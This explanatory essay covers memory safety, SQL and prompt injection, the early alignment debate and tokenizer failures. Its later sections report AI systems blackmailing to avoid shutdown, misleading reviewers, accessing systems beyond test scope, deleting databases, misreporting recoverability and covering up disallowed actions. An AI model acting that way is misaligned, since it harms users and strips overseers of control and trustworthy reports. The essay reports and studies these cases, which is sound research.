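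Rust does not help when a program does the wrong thing inside its own memory. The data transfer tool curl is written in C, and a memory-safe language would probably have prevented only 14 (17 percent) of the 81 vulnerabilities that the project confirmed in 2026 up to mid-November, according to *Actual curl rewrites in rust* by its lead developer, Stenberg (2026). Ubuntu, a version of Linux, has replaced basic commands for copying and deleting files with Rust versions. These have drawn 44 security advisories, none of them for memory bugs, according to *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026), published by Botmonster Tech, a small technology site.

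### The Android record

Android's developers began to favour memory-safe languages for new code around 2019. Memory errors caused 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019, according to Google. That share fell to 24 percent in 2024 and, by Vander Stoep's figures, to below 20 percent in 2025. The number of memory vulnerabilities also fell, from 223 in 2019 (The Hacker News, 2025) to a projected 36 in 2024.

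The drop was this large even though most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages in 2024. Google's explanation is that vulnerabilities have a half-life, because people keep finding and fixing them. If a vulnerability lasts *λ* years on average, a fraction e^(−*t*/*λ*) of them remains after *t* years. With *λ* at 2.5 years, the value in Google's simulation, new code has about 7.4 (e²) times as many vulnerabilities per line as five-year-old code. Lifetimes Alexopoulos and colleagues measured across open-source projects in 2022 give a factor of 3.4. Most memory bugs are therefore in recent code, and a team that writes its new code in a safe language can leave most of the old code alone.

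Vander Stoep puts Android's historical rate for C and C++ at about 1,000 memory vulnerabilities per million lines. Android has about 5 million lines of Rust and one known memory vulnerability, the near miss, for a rate of 0.2 per million. Roughly 200,000 of those lines are unsafe Rust, which would have produced about 200 vulnerabilities at the C and C++ rate.

Rust's rate is very uncertain because it is based on one event, and a true rate of about one per million lines could have produced so few by chance. Much of the Rust code is also young, so people have had less time to find its faults. But neither point comes close to explaining a thousandfold gap, and the compiler's rules give good reason to expect a large difference.

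The overall decline in Android is harder to attribute. Teams weren't assigned languages at random. Google was also hardening its old C and C++ code during the same years, and it says this may have helped. Some of the new safe code was in Java and Kotlin. The record doesn't show how much each cause contributed, though it fits the half-life account well.

The percentages also depend on how many vulnerabilities of other kinds people find. The counts and shares together imply about 70 of these in 2019 and about 114 in 2024, so the memory share would have fallen somewhat even if the number of memory bugs had not. A low share can mean little by itself, since curl's is 17 percent, about as low as Android's, and curl is still written in C.

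This matters more in 2026 because AI tools have changed the search for vulnerabilities. *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery* (Kovacs, 2026) reports Google's finding that vulnerabilities discovered by AI are more likely to let an attacker run code remotely. Android's November 2026 update alone fixed 216 vulnerabilities (Abdullahi, 2026, *Google Fixes 216 Android Vulnerabilities*), more than the total implied for all of 2024, although the two counts may not cover the same components. The share of 2026 vulnerabilities that are memory bugs would partly reflect what the new tools are good at finding. Old code still has memory bugs. Android's December release fixed one that let the decoder for MPEG-2, a video format from the 1990s, write outside its memory (RodHat, 2026, *Android 17 QPR2*).

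### Why it took so long

Automatic bounds checking dates back at least to the early 1960s, when Tony Hoare, then a programmer at the British computer maker Elliott Brothers, designed a compiler for ALGOL 60. The programs it produced checked every array position against the array's bounds each time they used one. The company delivered the compiler in mid-1963. In his Turing Award lecture, *The Emperor's Old Clothes*, Hoare (1980) recalled that the company later asked customers whether they wanted an option to turn the checks off for speed. All of them said no, because they knew how often out-of-bounds errors happened in real use. Hoare noted "with fear and horror" that language designers and users still had not learned this lesson by 1980, and said that in any respectable branch of engineering, leaving out such precautions would long have been illegal.

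C came out of Bell Labs in the early 1970s along with Unix, and it had no such checks. It produced small, fast programs and gave programmers direct control of the machine. As more systems used C, new components had to work with C code, which was a reason to write them in C too.

There was also a technical obstacle to replacing C. Until Rust, most memory-safe languages relied on a garbage collector, software that runs alongside a program to find and free unused memory. A garbage collector uses extra memory and can interrupt the program at inconvenient times. Vander Stoep points out that operating systems need control and predictability, so Java and Kotlin could take over only part of the work in Android. Before Rust, replacing C with a garbage-collected language often meant giving up part of the task, which fails the replacement test.

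But that excuses only the errors involving time, because bounds checks need no garbage collector. Ada, which the US Department of Defense adopted in the 1980s, had bounds checks and could run close to the hardware, but most of the industry didn't follow. Google has since switched on bounds checks in the standard C++ library it uses, as Slashdot's *What Happened After Google Retrofitted Memory Safety Onto Its C++ Codebase?* reported in 2024. Existing code could therefore have had much of Hoare's protection earlier.

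Fil-C, a version of C, can make old C code fully memory-safe, but *Memory Safety at Scale* (Rebert, 2026) quotes estimates that it needs up to four times as many processor cycles and perhaps three to six times as much memory. The alternative is to rewrite the code in another language. According to Bun's account, until very recently no project of its size could realistically do that.

### Whether AI is shortening the delay

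AI has made the rewriting itself much faster. Andreas Kling, who leads the Ladybird browser project, moved part of its JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust in early 2026. Kling (2026) reports that the port produced about 25,000 lines in two weeks instead of several months, and that its output was identical to the original's on every test. Willison (2026) notes in *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* that Kling chose what to port and directed the AI tools throughout. In Bun's much larger move, AI agents converted 535,000 lines in 11 days, according to Botmonster Tech.

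Arvinte and Cornelius, at Intel, tested how far automation can go without a project's own tests. Their tool gave a language model one small piece of a C program at a time and had it try again until the Rust version compiled with no unsafe code. It translated 112,000 lines of version-control software at about 55 cents for each of 4,600 pieces, or some $2,500 in all. The translation compiled, but several commands crashed immediately. In one place the new code compared the addresses of two pieces of data instead of their contents, which was memory-safe but always gave the result "different". In other places the model had replaced file functions with empty stand-ins, which also compile. With eight hours of work and another $6.50 of AI use, a developer completely repaired one important command and got the project's benchmark to run.

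The same tool produced translations that passed every test for 75 of 80 smaller C projects with good tests to guide it. Tests matter because the compiler can confirm that a translation is memory-safe, but not that it behaves like the original.

A finished translation also needs someone to maintain it. One AI rewrite of curl cost its maker a reported $8,600 and took a little over three weeks. In that time curl's own developers fixed about 200 bugs, and Stenberg points out that the copy has none of those fixes. He doesn't plan to switch. Even Ladybird keeps C++ as its main language, according to heise online's *Ladybird browser integrates Rust with AI help*.

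Alex Rebert, who works on memory safety at Google, suggested in April 2026 that the industry's transition might last until 2060, or until 2035 if AI speeds up software work by 10 to 100 times. He put question marks on both dates in his slides. He also listed what would remain after a "great rewrite", including firmware, which deals with hardware that no language can check, and C libraries that nobody has converted. AI is clearly shortening the delay for projects that have thorough tests and owners who want to move. For widely used code whose maintainers don't want to move, AI has so far produced copies rather than converting the originals.

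### An apostrophe in a database query

SQL is the language in which programs send requests to most databases. Imagine a library website with a box for an author's name. When someone types Woolf, the site builds this request and sends it to the database:

`SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = 'Woolf'`

The quotation marks show where the name begins and ends. Now someone types O'Brien:

`SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = 'O'Brien'`

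The database takes the name to be O, because the apostrophe closes the quotation. It then tries to read the rest as part of the command and reports an error. The reader has accidentally put part of a name where instructions belong. In SQL injection, an attacker does this on purpose, with valid SQL after the apostrophe, and may be able to read or change the whole database.

Programmers can treat this case by case by marking every apostrophe in the input as ordinary text. They then have to remember to do it, correctly, everywhere the site builds a request. A parameterised query removes the need. The site sends the command with a gap in it:

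`SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = ?`

A parameterized query sends the name typed into a search box, such as O'Brien, separately from the SQL command. The database has already parsed the command, so it only compares the seven characters with the names it stores, and nothing typed in the box can become an instruction.

The gap can hold only a value, such as a name or a date, so a programmer who lets visitors choose which column to sort by still has to build that part of the command some other way. Parameterising a query also doesn't stop it from fetching the wrong customer's records.

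Attackers knew about SQL injection in the 1990s, when parameterised queries were already available. Java's standard database interface included them in 1997. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in the centre's December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that attacks nevertheless peaked around 2010, when SQL had become a core part of many websites and few of them had protected themselves. He credits a decade of break-ins and leaks with bringing about better defaults, and says that SQL injection is now rare in websites. This is an expert's summary, and he gives no counts to support it.

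### A boundary, and people who adopt it

David C puts buffer overflows and SQL injection in the same class, because in both an attacker supplies data that the system ends up running as instructions. Both went away because someone could state a boundary exactly and a machine could enforce it without judging anyone's intentions. For a buffer, the boundary is its size, such as 16 bytes. For a SQL query, it is the separation between the command and the data, so a name like O'Brien can be handled without checking whether it looks suspicious.

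Most of curl's 67 other vulnerabilities probably lack a boundary of this kind, since a compiler has no general way to know what a program was supposed to do. Sometimes a designer can create one, as the inventors of parameterised queries did by splitting one message into two. (Prompt injection, in which an AI system wrongly treats text it reads as an instruction, is hard partly because a language model receives everything as one stream of tokens.)

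The boundary does nothing until people adopt the design that enforces it, and for both faults adoption took much longer than invention. Adoption goes faster when the safe design is the default or has other advantages. Vander Stoep reports that Android's developers roll back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones, and spend about 25 percent less time reviewing Rust code. They therefore have reasons besides security to choose Rust. Small open-source libraries are in a worse position. Many other programs depend on them, but they have very little money or staff for security, according to the American think tank IFP. IFP expects the shortage now to be of people to review translated code, not of ways to translate it.

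## Misread wishes, unsafe exploration and side effects: what common sense removed

Much of the early worry about advanced AI was that a machine would follow the literal wording of an instruction and miss what the person meant. A compiler can stop a program from writing outside its memory without knowing what the programmer wants, but no such rule could prevent this kind of harm, because it depended on what the person meant. Language models mostly avoid this mistake, although nobody found a way to write down what people mean. Researchers still disagree about how much of the original problem went away, and AI agents have since done real damage while carrying out tasks they had understood correctly.

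### The Outcome Pump

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described the fear in 2007 with an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump. It contains a small time machine that rewinds events with a probability that depends on how they turned out, so outcomes that rarely trigger a rewind become likely. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, and the device rewinds 99 percent of the time after heads and 1 percent of the time after tails. The toss that finally stands will be tails 99 times in 100.

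Now the owner's mother is trapped in a burning building. The device doesn't take requests in English, so the owner identifies her with a photograph and makes a rewind less likely the further she gets from the middle of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body far from the building, which satisfies the request. If the owner forbids explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Each patch rules out one event, but the owner cares about many things. The owner wants her alive, unburned and not terrified, and would accept losing the family dog but not a neighbour. Yudkowsky concluded that a wish is safe only if the device shares all the values that led the person to make it.

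The Outcome Pump has no intelligence, which became important later. Yudkowsky has since said that the story is about how much information human values contain, and therefore how much a machine's aims must include. He did not mean to predict that an intelligent machine would fail to understand people.

### A broom that can't be sure the cauldron is full

Ten years later, in a talk at Google, MIRI's executive director turned the fear into a computer program. Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, took his example from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Mickey's program might work like this:

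1. Score the result 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't.
2. For each action the broom could take, estimate the expected score, which here is the probability that the cauldron ends up full.
3. Take an action with a high estimate.

Soares saw two difficulties. The score leaves out everything else that Mickey cares about, such as a dry floor, and the program never reaches a point where it has done enough. Say the cauldron might have a leak, so the broom is only 99.9 percent sure that it is full, and one more bucket would make it 99.95 percent sure. The bucket adds 0.0005 to the expected score and the flood subtracts nothing, so the broom fetches the bucket. Mickey could subtract 0.01 for a wet floor, which would stop the broom in this case. But for the same gain of 0.0005, the broom would still do any damage that Mickey had not thought to list.

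The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Soares quotes, put the point more generally. If a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its score depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the rest to extreme values, and some of those may be things people care about. Soares added that such a program has a reason to resist being switched off, since an idle broom is less likely to fill the cauldron.

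He expected engineers to build systems that learn human values over time, rather than write out the missing terms by hand. He divided this work into designing a good process for learning values and making sure the system searched for actions that would promote those values.

### How the intended meaning came with the text

Reinforcement learning dominated AI research at the time, and its best-known systems started with no knowledge of people. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned the board game Go by playing millions of games against itself. In 2019 Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, all leading AI researchers, were still debating whether anyone could get an AI to understand human values, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*.

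Pretraining on human text supplied much of that understanding as a by-product. In a news story where a woman shouts that her mother is inside a burning house, the word after "a firefighter ran to fetch a" is much more likely to be "ladder" than "bomb". Over an enormous number of such passages, a model can lower its average prediction error by getting better at predicting what people want from one another, including what they leave unsaid. Developers then train it to answer requests as a helpful person would, and neither stage requires anyone to assign a number to the mother's life.

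The replacement test gives a fairly clear result here. The task is to carry out a request as the person meant it, and the feature to replace is the hand-written score. When a model trained on human text reads the request in ordinary language instead, it doesn't propose blowing up the gas main. That extreme literalness arose because machines could accept a goal only as a formula.

Ordinary misunderstandings remain. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"*, argue that no request can list all its exceptions. They repeat a joke from a 1987 book by Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, in which someone asks whether there is water in the refrigerator and is told yes, in the cells of the eggplant. They also distinguish two ways an AI agent can go wrong. It may take a request too literally, as the god Dionysus did with King Midas, or it may do what the person wanted but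 damage other things in the process. No major benchmark tests for either failure, they say, so it is hard to measure how rare misreadings have become.

In a later essay, *AIs as Modern Genies*, Schneier and Raghavan go further and say that AI does not yet pick up the unstated context of a request. The essay's real incidents don't support this very well. In one, an agent got its user into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations. The agent interpreted the request correctly and fulfilled it, but disregarded the other people in the class, which is the second kind of failure.

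### What Barnett claimed

In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that MIRI's leaders should treat this change as good news. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, usually did what people intended and gave sensible answers to moral questions. The argument that followed is easy to misread, because the people in it were discussing at least three abilities:

- **Understanding** means that a system can predict what people would approve of.
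- **Specification** means that people have a procedure they can consult, which tells them how good or bad an outcome is.
- **Motivation** means that the system acts to bring about the outcomes that people consider good.

Barnett's claim was about specification. He said repeatedly that MIRI had never expected advanced AI to lack understanding, and he did not claim that GPT-4 was motivated by human values. Specification requires more than understanding because the values also have to be legible, meaning people can access them. A system might understand human values perfectly and still lie about them or say nothing. GPT-4 would judge almost any outcome in plain words, and Barnett thought its judgments were approaching the quality of an average person's. In principle, someone could write a program that proposes plans, describes the likely result of each to the model and rejects those the model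 calls bad.

Barnett also argued that MIRI had expected specification to be difficult. Soares had written in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task, and in his 2017 talk he treated learning values as critical work in its own right. Yudkowsky had often cited the complexity of human values as a reason to expect trouble, and had described even a limited instruction, such as curing cancer without killing patients, as hard to communicate to a machine. Barnett reasoned that if a commercial chatbot could now follow that instruction, part of the problem had turned out to be easier than MIRI thought.

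### The replies, and Barnett's answer

Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had misunderstood why complexity mattered. In his view, it had always been straightforward to make a capable system predict human judgements, but hard to shape what it prefers. Complex values make shaping preferences harder because more information has to get into them by an unreliable method. As an invented example, if values consist of 100 separate pieces and training gets each one right 99 percent of the time, it gets all 100 right only 37 percent of the time.

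That calculation assumes the pieces are independent. Some people who sided with Barnett thought this assumption was wrong for language models, which already have a concept of what people want before anyone trains them to behave well. Training might then only have to point the model at that concept to get all 100 pieces together. Much of the disagreement is about whether training can do this reliably, which experiments can address.

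Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, doubted that a model's verdicts were much use. A program that asks GPT-4 what is good would be short, he said, but so would one that dials a random phone number and asks whoever answers. Nobody thinks the second program would make a superintelligence safe. One reply was that a stranger is slow and knows nothing about the situation, while a model can follow every step of a plan. This is a fair answer about the quality of the advice, but better advice doesn't give the system that receives it a reason to follow it.

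Soares made a different objection. A model may know that someone should call an ambulance when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre, but he didn't think any number of such answers would identify what a very powerful system should pursue. Small errors matter more when a system searches for plans that score well. Suppose a judge wrongly approves one plan in 10,000. It will almost always be right about a plan that a person brings to it. But a system that searches through a million plans will come across about 100 bad ones that the judge approves, and if those happen to get the highest ratings, the system will choose one of them. (The same mechanism is behind reward hacking.)

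Soares also conceded that it was probably right to point a system at human values indirectly instead of describing them, and that this would deal with the difficulty most people think of first. He thought the larger difficulty was making a system aim at any chosen target.

Barnett answered that his critics had raised the standard. In the 2007 story, he argued, the owner could make the judgements missing from the wish, so a system with an ordinary person's judgement should suffice. He asked for an example of a judgement that people could make but models still couldn't by, say, 2028. Soares proposed training a model only on material from before 1991 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He did not expect the next generation of models to come up with indirect pointing without having read about it. He acknowledged that this only partly tests the ability in question. It tests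 originality more than the ability to tell good outcomes from bad ones.

Soares's 2017 talk partly supports each side. He presented value learning as hard and important, as Barnett says. But he also said the most neglected part was the other half of the work, connecting the learned values to the search for actions. How much of the problem dissolved depends on how one defines "specifying human values."

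| What the task is taken to be | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Writing human values as a formula for a machine that can't read | Dissolved, because nobody needs the formula |
| Getting a usable verdict on everyday outcomes, about as good as a person's | Mostly dissolved, with some errors left |
| Defining a target that stays right when a far more capable system pursues it | Still open |
| Making a system act on the verdict | Persists, with partial solutions for current models |

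Barnett was writing mainly about the second row, and he seems to have been right about it. Soares and Yudkowsky were more concerned with the last two rows.

### Knowing and acting

Views about the last row had diverged by early 2026. Transformer interviewed Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had left an AI safety job because he saw no point in more speculative work on the problem. He thinks pretraining gives a model a fairly innate understanding of human values, and developers have room to fail many times and learn from it. Jan Leike, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, also favours improving safeguards step by step. But he says researchers are still working "on easy mode", because models aren't really superhuman yet.

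Leike's colleague Evan Hubinger agrees that the decisive problem will be overseeing systems smarter than people. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he called most current models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about later ones. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, told Transformer that methods for supervising strong models had worked better than he expected, but that a lot would break once models far exceeded human ability.

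The favourable view of current models is disputed. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes agents whose write-ups convinced reviewers that the agents had accomplished something they had not. The agents understood the assignment, and their write-ups occasionally misled even reviewers who had been told to look for exactly that type of cheating.

Anthropic has done the most detailed work on the gap between knowing and acting. In 2025 its researchers put models into fictional dilemmas, and some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause and tried several remedies, mostly on the older model Claude Sonnet 4. Their evidence pointed to a gap in the safety training rather than, as they had suspected, to later training accidentally rewarding such behaviour. Nearly all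 of the safety training had consisted of conversations, while the tests gave the model tools and let it act. They believe that in this unfamiliar setting the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including how science fiction leads readers to expect an AI to behave. The model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

If this explanation is right, models learned from the same text both what people mean and how fictional machines misbehave. That would help explain how a model can identify the right answer but act on a different one.

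To reduce misbehaviour, the team fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced a temptation like those in the tests and resisted it. The average rate of misbehaviour across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22 percent to 15 percent. Adding explicit reasoning about ethics to the examples lowered the rate to about 3 percent, and using nearly three times as much of this data lowered it to about 1 percent.

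A very different set of examples worked as well with one twenty-eighth as much text. In these examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI only gave advice, so the training never showed an AI being tempted. The most important step was the last, in which a model rewrote each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's written constitution. Without this step, the trained model misbehaved 19 percent of the time.

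Claude Sonnet 4 itself drafted and rewrote this advice, so the same model that misbehaved in 22 percent of the tests could write advice good enough to train the misbehaviour out of it. It could describe good conduct when asked, but before the extra training it didn't always act accordingly. This fits the distinction Yudkowsky and Soares insisted on. Yet the remedy was small, needed few resources, and carried over to situations very different from the training examples, which is closer to what Barnett's side would predict.

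The main uncertainty now is how far such training carries over to new situations. Kutasov and colleagues found that training directly on test-like cases improved the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, in this way. It almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs worked better. It cut one model's blackmail rate from 65 percent to 19 percent, and improvements of this kind survived later reinforcement learning.

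OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less encouraging result from a similar method. Documents about badly behaved AIs made a model behave worse in closely related situations, but these effects tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. In more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the documents described good AIs or bad ones. The two companies used different models, documents and tests, so their results don't flatly contradict each other, but together they make it risky to assume that either result would hold for a new model.

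Anthropic's view became more cautious over the year. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Researchers have partly solved the problem of getting current models to act on what they know, but the problem has not dissolved, because the gap between what models know and what they do can return in each new setting.

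### Which problems competence removes

In 2021 Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at Redwood Research, made a more general argument about which safety problems will go away as systems improve. He proposed that some disappear in the limit of competence, meaning for a system that is extremely good at everything it does. Such a system would easily understand what people want. It also wouldn't explore unsafely, because an agent that wrecks itself while learning can't achieve its own goal.

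His list of disappearing problems originally included side effects. A reader objected that a system may know perfectly well that people would dislike a side effect and cause it anyway. Shlegeris agreed and took side effects off the list. (Amodei and colleagues had drawn the same line in 2016, when they wrote that perfect learning would not cure a wrong objective.)

A simple formula shows why the two problems come apart. Suppose a plan brings the agent's task a benefit *b*, does damage *a* to the task itself, and does harm *h* to things outside it. If the agent gives outside harm a weight *w*, it carries out the plan when

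*b* > *a* + *wh*.

Greater competence improves the agent's estimates of *b*, *a* and *h*, but it doesn't change *w*.

The office robot in the 2016 paper might learn something worth 0.1 by putting a wet mop in a socket, with a 5 percent chance of destroying itself, a loss of 100. The expected damage *a* is therefore 5. A naive robot that thinks the risk is zero will try it, while a competent one won't, even if *w*, the weight it gives to harm to others, is zero. Knocking over a vase to save time also gains the robot 0.1, but it does no damage to the task and harms the vase's owner by, say, 20. A robot with *w* = 0 breaks the vase however clever it is. With *w* = 0.01, the weighted harm is 0.2, which exceeds the benefit, so the robot walks around the vase. Even a slight regard for others therefore prevents gross harm for a trivial gain, but an agent with the same regard will still do harm when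 it puts a very high value on finishing the job.

If the owner would notice the broken vase and switch the robot off, breaking the vase would also keep the robot from finishing its task. That gives the robot some reason to avoid breaking it, but this protects people only from harm they notice.

Another objection to Shlegeris's argument is that a system may become able to do something before it becomes able to do it safely, and reasoning about the limit hides this. For example, two systems at stage *n* might have different balances of power and wisdom, one with power *n* and wisdom *n*², the other with power *n*² and wisdom *n*. Both end up with unlimited wisdom, but at stage 10 the first has ten times as much wisdom as power and the second has a tenth as much. The second system could therefore do a lot of harm before the limit. This seems a serious objection to using the argument for forecasts,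 though it doesn't affect the argument about the limit itself.

The researcher John Wentworth claims that the core of the alignment problem is the same at every level of capability. If a system could have given someone the result they wanted but gave them one they didn't want, he calls that an alignment problem, whether the system is a superintelligence or Google Maps. He thinks a problem that occurs at only one level of capability usually isn't about alignment.

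On this definition, the gym booking counts, but the Outcome Pump's blunder may not, since the device had no way to take in what its owner meant. The claim is partly true by definition, because anyone can relabel a problem that disappears as one that was never about alignment. It is still a useful warning against assuming that because understanding has improved, the rest has too. Even if the core problem stays the same, the available remedies may change. For example, a person can check every action of a weak system, but not of a very fast one.

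### Exploration disappeared, then came back

Pretraining involves no exploration, because the model only predicts text that people have already written. It takes no actions, so it can't break anything while it learns. For a few years, this removed the worry about unsafe exploration from the most advanced systems. The worry went away because the design changed, not because the systems became too competent to explore dangerously, so this doesn't confirm Shlegeris's argument.

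The worry about unsafe exploration returned when developers began to train language models as agents with reinforcement learning, which relies on trial and error. Exploration is less dangerous here than it was for the mopping robot, because the model starts with habits learned from human text instead of random movements, and developers usually confine it to a sandbox, a closed environment where its actions can't affect anything real. The sandbox solves the problem rather than dissolving it, because the model still explores and safety depends on the sandbox containing its actions.

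In 2026 Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* described four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. An outside partner had built the test environment, and a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet, although the models had been told it was a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including records of reinforcement learning. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million for closer review by Claude, which found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe.

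This is reassuring about exploration in training, with some reservations. Anthropic searched its own records using its own model, and an earlier search of 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four incidents. Four in 481 million is also not a meaningful accident rate, because an agent without an internet connection could not do this kind of harm.

### The accident record of working agents

Agents in ordinary use have caused both kinds of loss that the formula separates. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted his project's live database during a freeze on changes. The agent told him he couldn't get the data back, but he found that he could. Schneier and Raghavan describe an agent at another company that ran into a problem during a routine task in April 2026, tried to fix it and ended up deleting the company's database and all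 its backups.

Deleting the user's own data defeats the purpose of the work, so better judgement should make it rarer. These cases fit the objection about the order in which abilities arrive, because an agent can learn to operate a database before it learns to recognise which mistakes are permanent. The gym booking is different because the user got the place and other people lost out. A less capable agent would probably have reported that the class was full. Checking requests for bad intentions would not have helped either, because, as Schneier (2026) points out in *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue*, "the instructions were fine".

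The more serious cases come from tests of hacking ability, which developers run with some safeguards switched off. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a puzzle in a simulated network and deliberately left it connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs (21 percent), the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. This rate comes from a setting that encourages hacking and lacks the usual protections.

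Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to security failures and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task". Anthropic did not attribute them to a misunderstanding of the task. In the formula, *w* was too small compared with the value the model put on finishing. Lindsey adds that AI systems have tried to cover up disallowed actions, which suggests that in those cases the model had some understanding of what was disallowed.

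Models also overreach in smaller ways in everyday work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described cases from testing and from the company's own use of Claude. In some, the model submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. In others, it worked around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic judged that the cases found so far had minimal impact.

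## Failures that come from how a model reads and writes text

Models that could usually tell what a person meant still miscounted the r's in "strawberry". Researchers blamed this on models reading text as tokens rather than letters. They blamed two other failures on models learning and writing by predicting one token after another, from left to right. Engineers have since built models that work differently, and researchers have measured what happens when the suspected feature is gone.

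### Letters inside tokens

A tokenizer splits text into tokens before the model processes it. Most tokenizers build their vocabulary by starting with single bytes and repeatedly merging the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a large sample of text into a new token, until there are perhaps 100,000 tokens. Common words end up as one token and rarer words as several. The model receives only a number for each token. If "strawberry" is split into "straw" and "berry", the two numbers don't show which letters they stand for.

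This makes counting harder, but not impossible. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that the number of r's in a word is the sum of the r's in its tokens, so a model could in principle store a count for each token, such as one for "straw" and two for "berry". The model has to learn these counts token by token, though, while a person can just look at the word.

Tokens that are rare in the training data can also cause failures. In 2023 people found that some OpenAI models could not repeat the string "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username, and produced unrelated words or evasive replies instead. The username was probably common in the text used to build the tokenizer but almost absent from the text used to train the model, so the model never learned to use its token. This failure is an artifact of the tokenizer, since a model that reads bytes has no token for a whole username.

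### Reading bytes instead

A byte has 256 possible values, and a plain English letter takes up one byte. A model that reads bytes therefore receives "strawberry" as ten separate symbols. The drawback is that it has to process about four times as many positions as a model that reads tokens, because an average token covers about four bytes.

Meta's Byte Latent Transformer reduces the cost by grouping bytes into patches. Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, describe how it works:

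1. A small model reads the text and estimates how uncertain each next byte is.
2. A new patch starts wherever the uncertainty is high. After "Who composed the Magic Flute?", the M of "Mozart" is hard to predict, but the letters after it are easy and can share a patch.
3. A small network combines the bytes of each patch, and a large transformer, which does most of the work, runs once per patch.
4. Another small network turns the result back into bytes.

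Pagnoni and colleagues tested the model on CUTE, a set of exercises such as spelling out a word or swapping two of its letters. The model got 99.9 percent of the spelling questions right, compared with 1.1 percent for a token-based model of the same size with the same training budget. Both were poor at swapping letters (11.5 and 2.6 percent), and the token-based model was better at deleting a word from a sentence.

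The test may have been unfair to the token-based models, which Pagnoni and colleagues say might have done better with other prompts. Two of these models scored zero when asked whether a word contained a certain letter. Guessing yes or no would be right about half the time, so they probably didn't answer in the expected form.

Patches also seem to bring back some of the problem. *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) trained small models with different mixtures of byte-level and word-level layers, and the models that worked on bytes throughout were best at manipulating letters. Most of the benefit came from letting attention compare individual bytes. *Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) also kept bytes throughout and got nearly perfect scores, even from a model with 200 million parameters (adjustable weights).

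| CUTE score, percent | Token-based | Byte-level |
|---|---|---|
| Pagnoni and colleagues, 8 billion parameters | 27.5 | 54.1 |
| Edman and Fraser, about 400 million, after practice on CUTE exercises alone | 46.4 | 97.5 |
| Wang and colleagues, 3 billion | 80.8 | 99.9 |

Only scores in the same row are comparable, because the groups prepared and tested their models differently. The scores depended heavily on practice. When Edman and Fraser mixed the exercises into ordinary text, at 1 percent of the total, the byte-level score fell to 55.8 and the token-based score to 33.1.

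### Whether better training fixed it anyway

Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Bolmo*, ran the most useful control. They converted Olmo 3, a token-based model with 7 billion parameters, into a byte-level model and trained it further on data that included about 0.04 percent spelling exercises. They also gave the original model the same extra training without converting it. On CUTE, Olmo 3 scored 56.9 percent before the extra training and 72.9 percent after it, while the byte-level version scored 78.6 percent. About three-quarters of the improvement came from the training and a quarter from the conversion. A purer byte-level design might have improved more, since Bolmo uses patches and inherited most of its weights from the token-based model.

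Token-based models also get better at these tasks as they grow. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) asked models how many characters a string contained. Within one family, accuracy rose from 70 percent at 2 billion parameters to 88 percent at 9 billion and 96 percent at 27 billion. But tokenization still affected accuracy. Models answering without written reasoning were right about 98 percent of the time for English words that were a single token, but only 46 percent for words of six or more tokens. Longer words have more tokens, so length explains some of this gap. However, random strings were easier than English words of the same length in 23 of the 25 comparisons that showed a clear difference. Random strings break into shorter tokens, which hide fewer letters from the model.

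Counting is also hard for reasons that have little to do with tokens. *CharBench* (2025) found that errors depended more on how often a letter occurred than on how the tokenizer split the word. The hardest SyntaxBench task was to copy the text between two character positions in a document of a few hundred words, and the best model succeeded 6.75 percent of the time. Reading bytes instead of tokens probably wouldn't help much, because the model would still have to count thousands of characters. An agent can avoid the problem by writing a one-line program.

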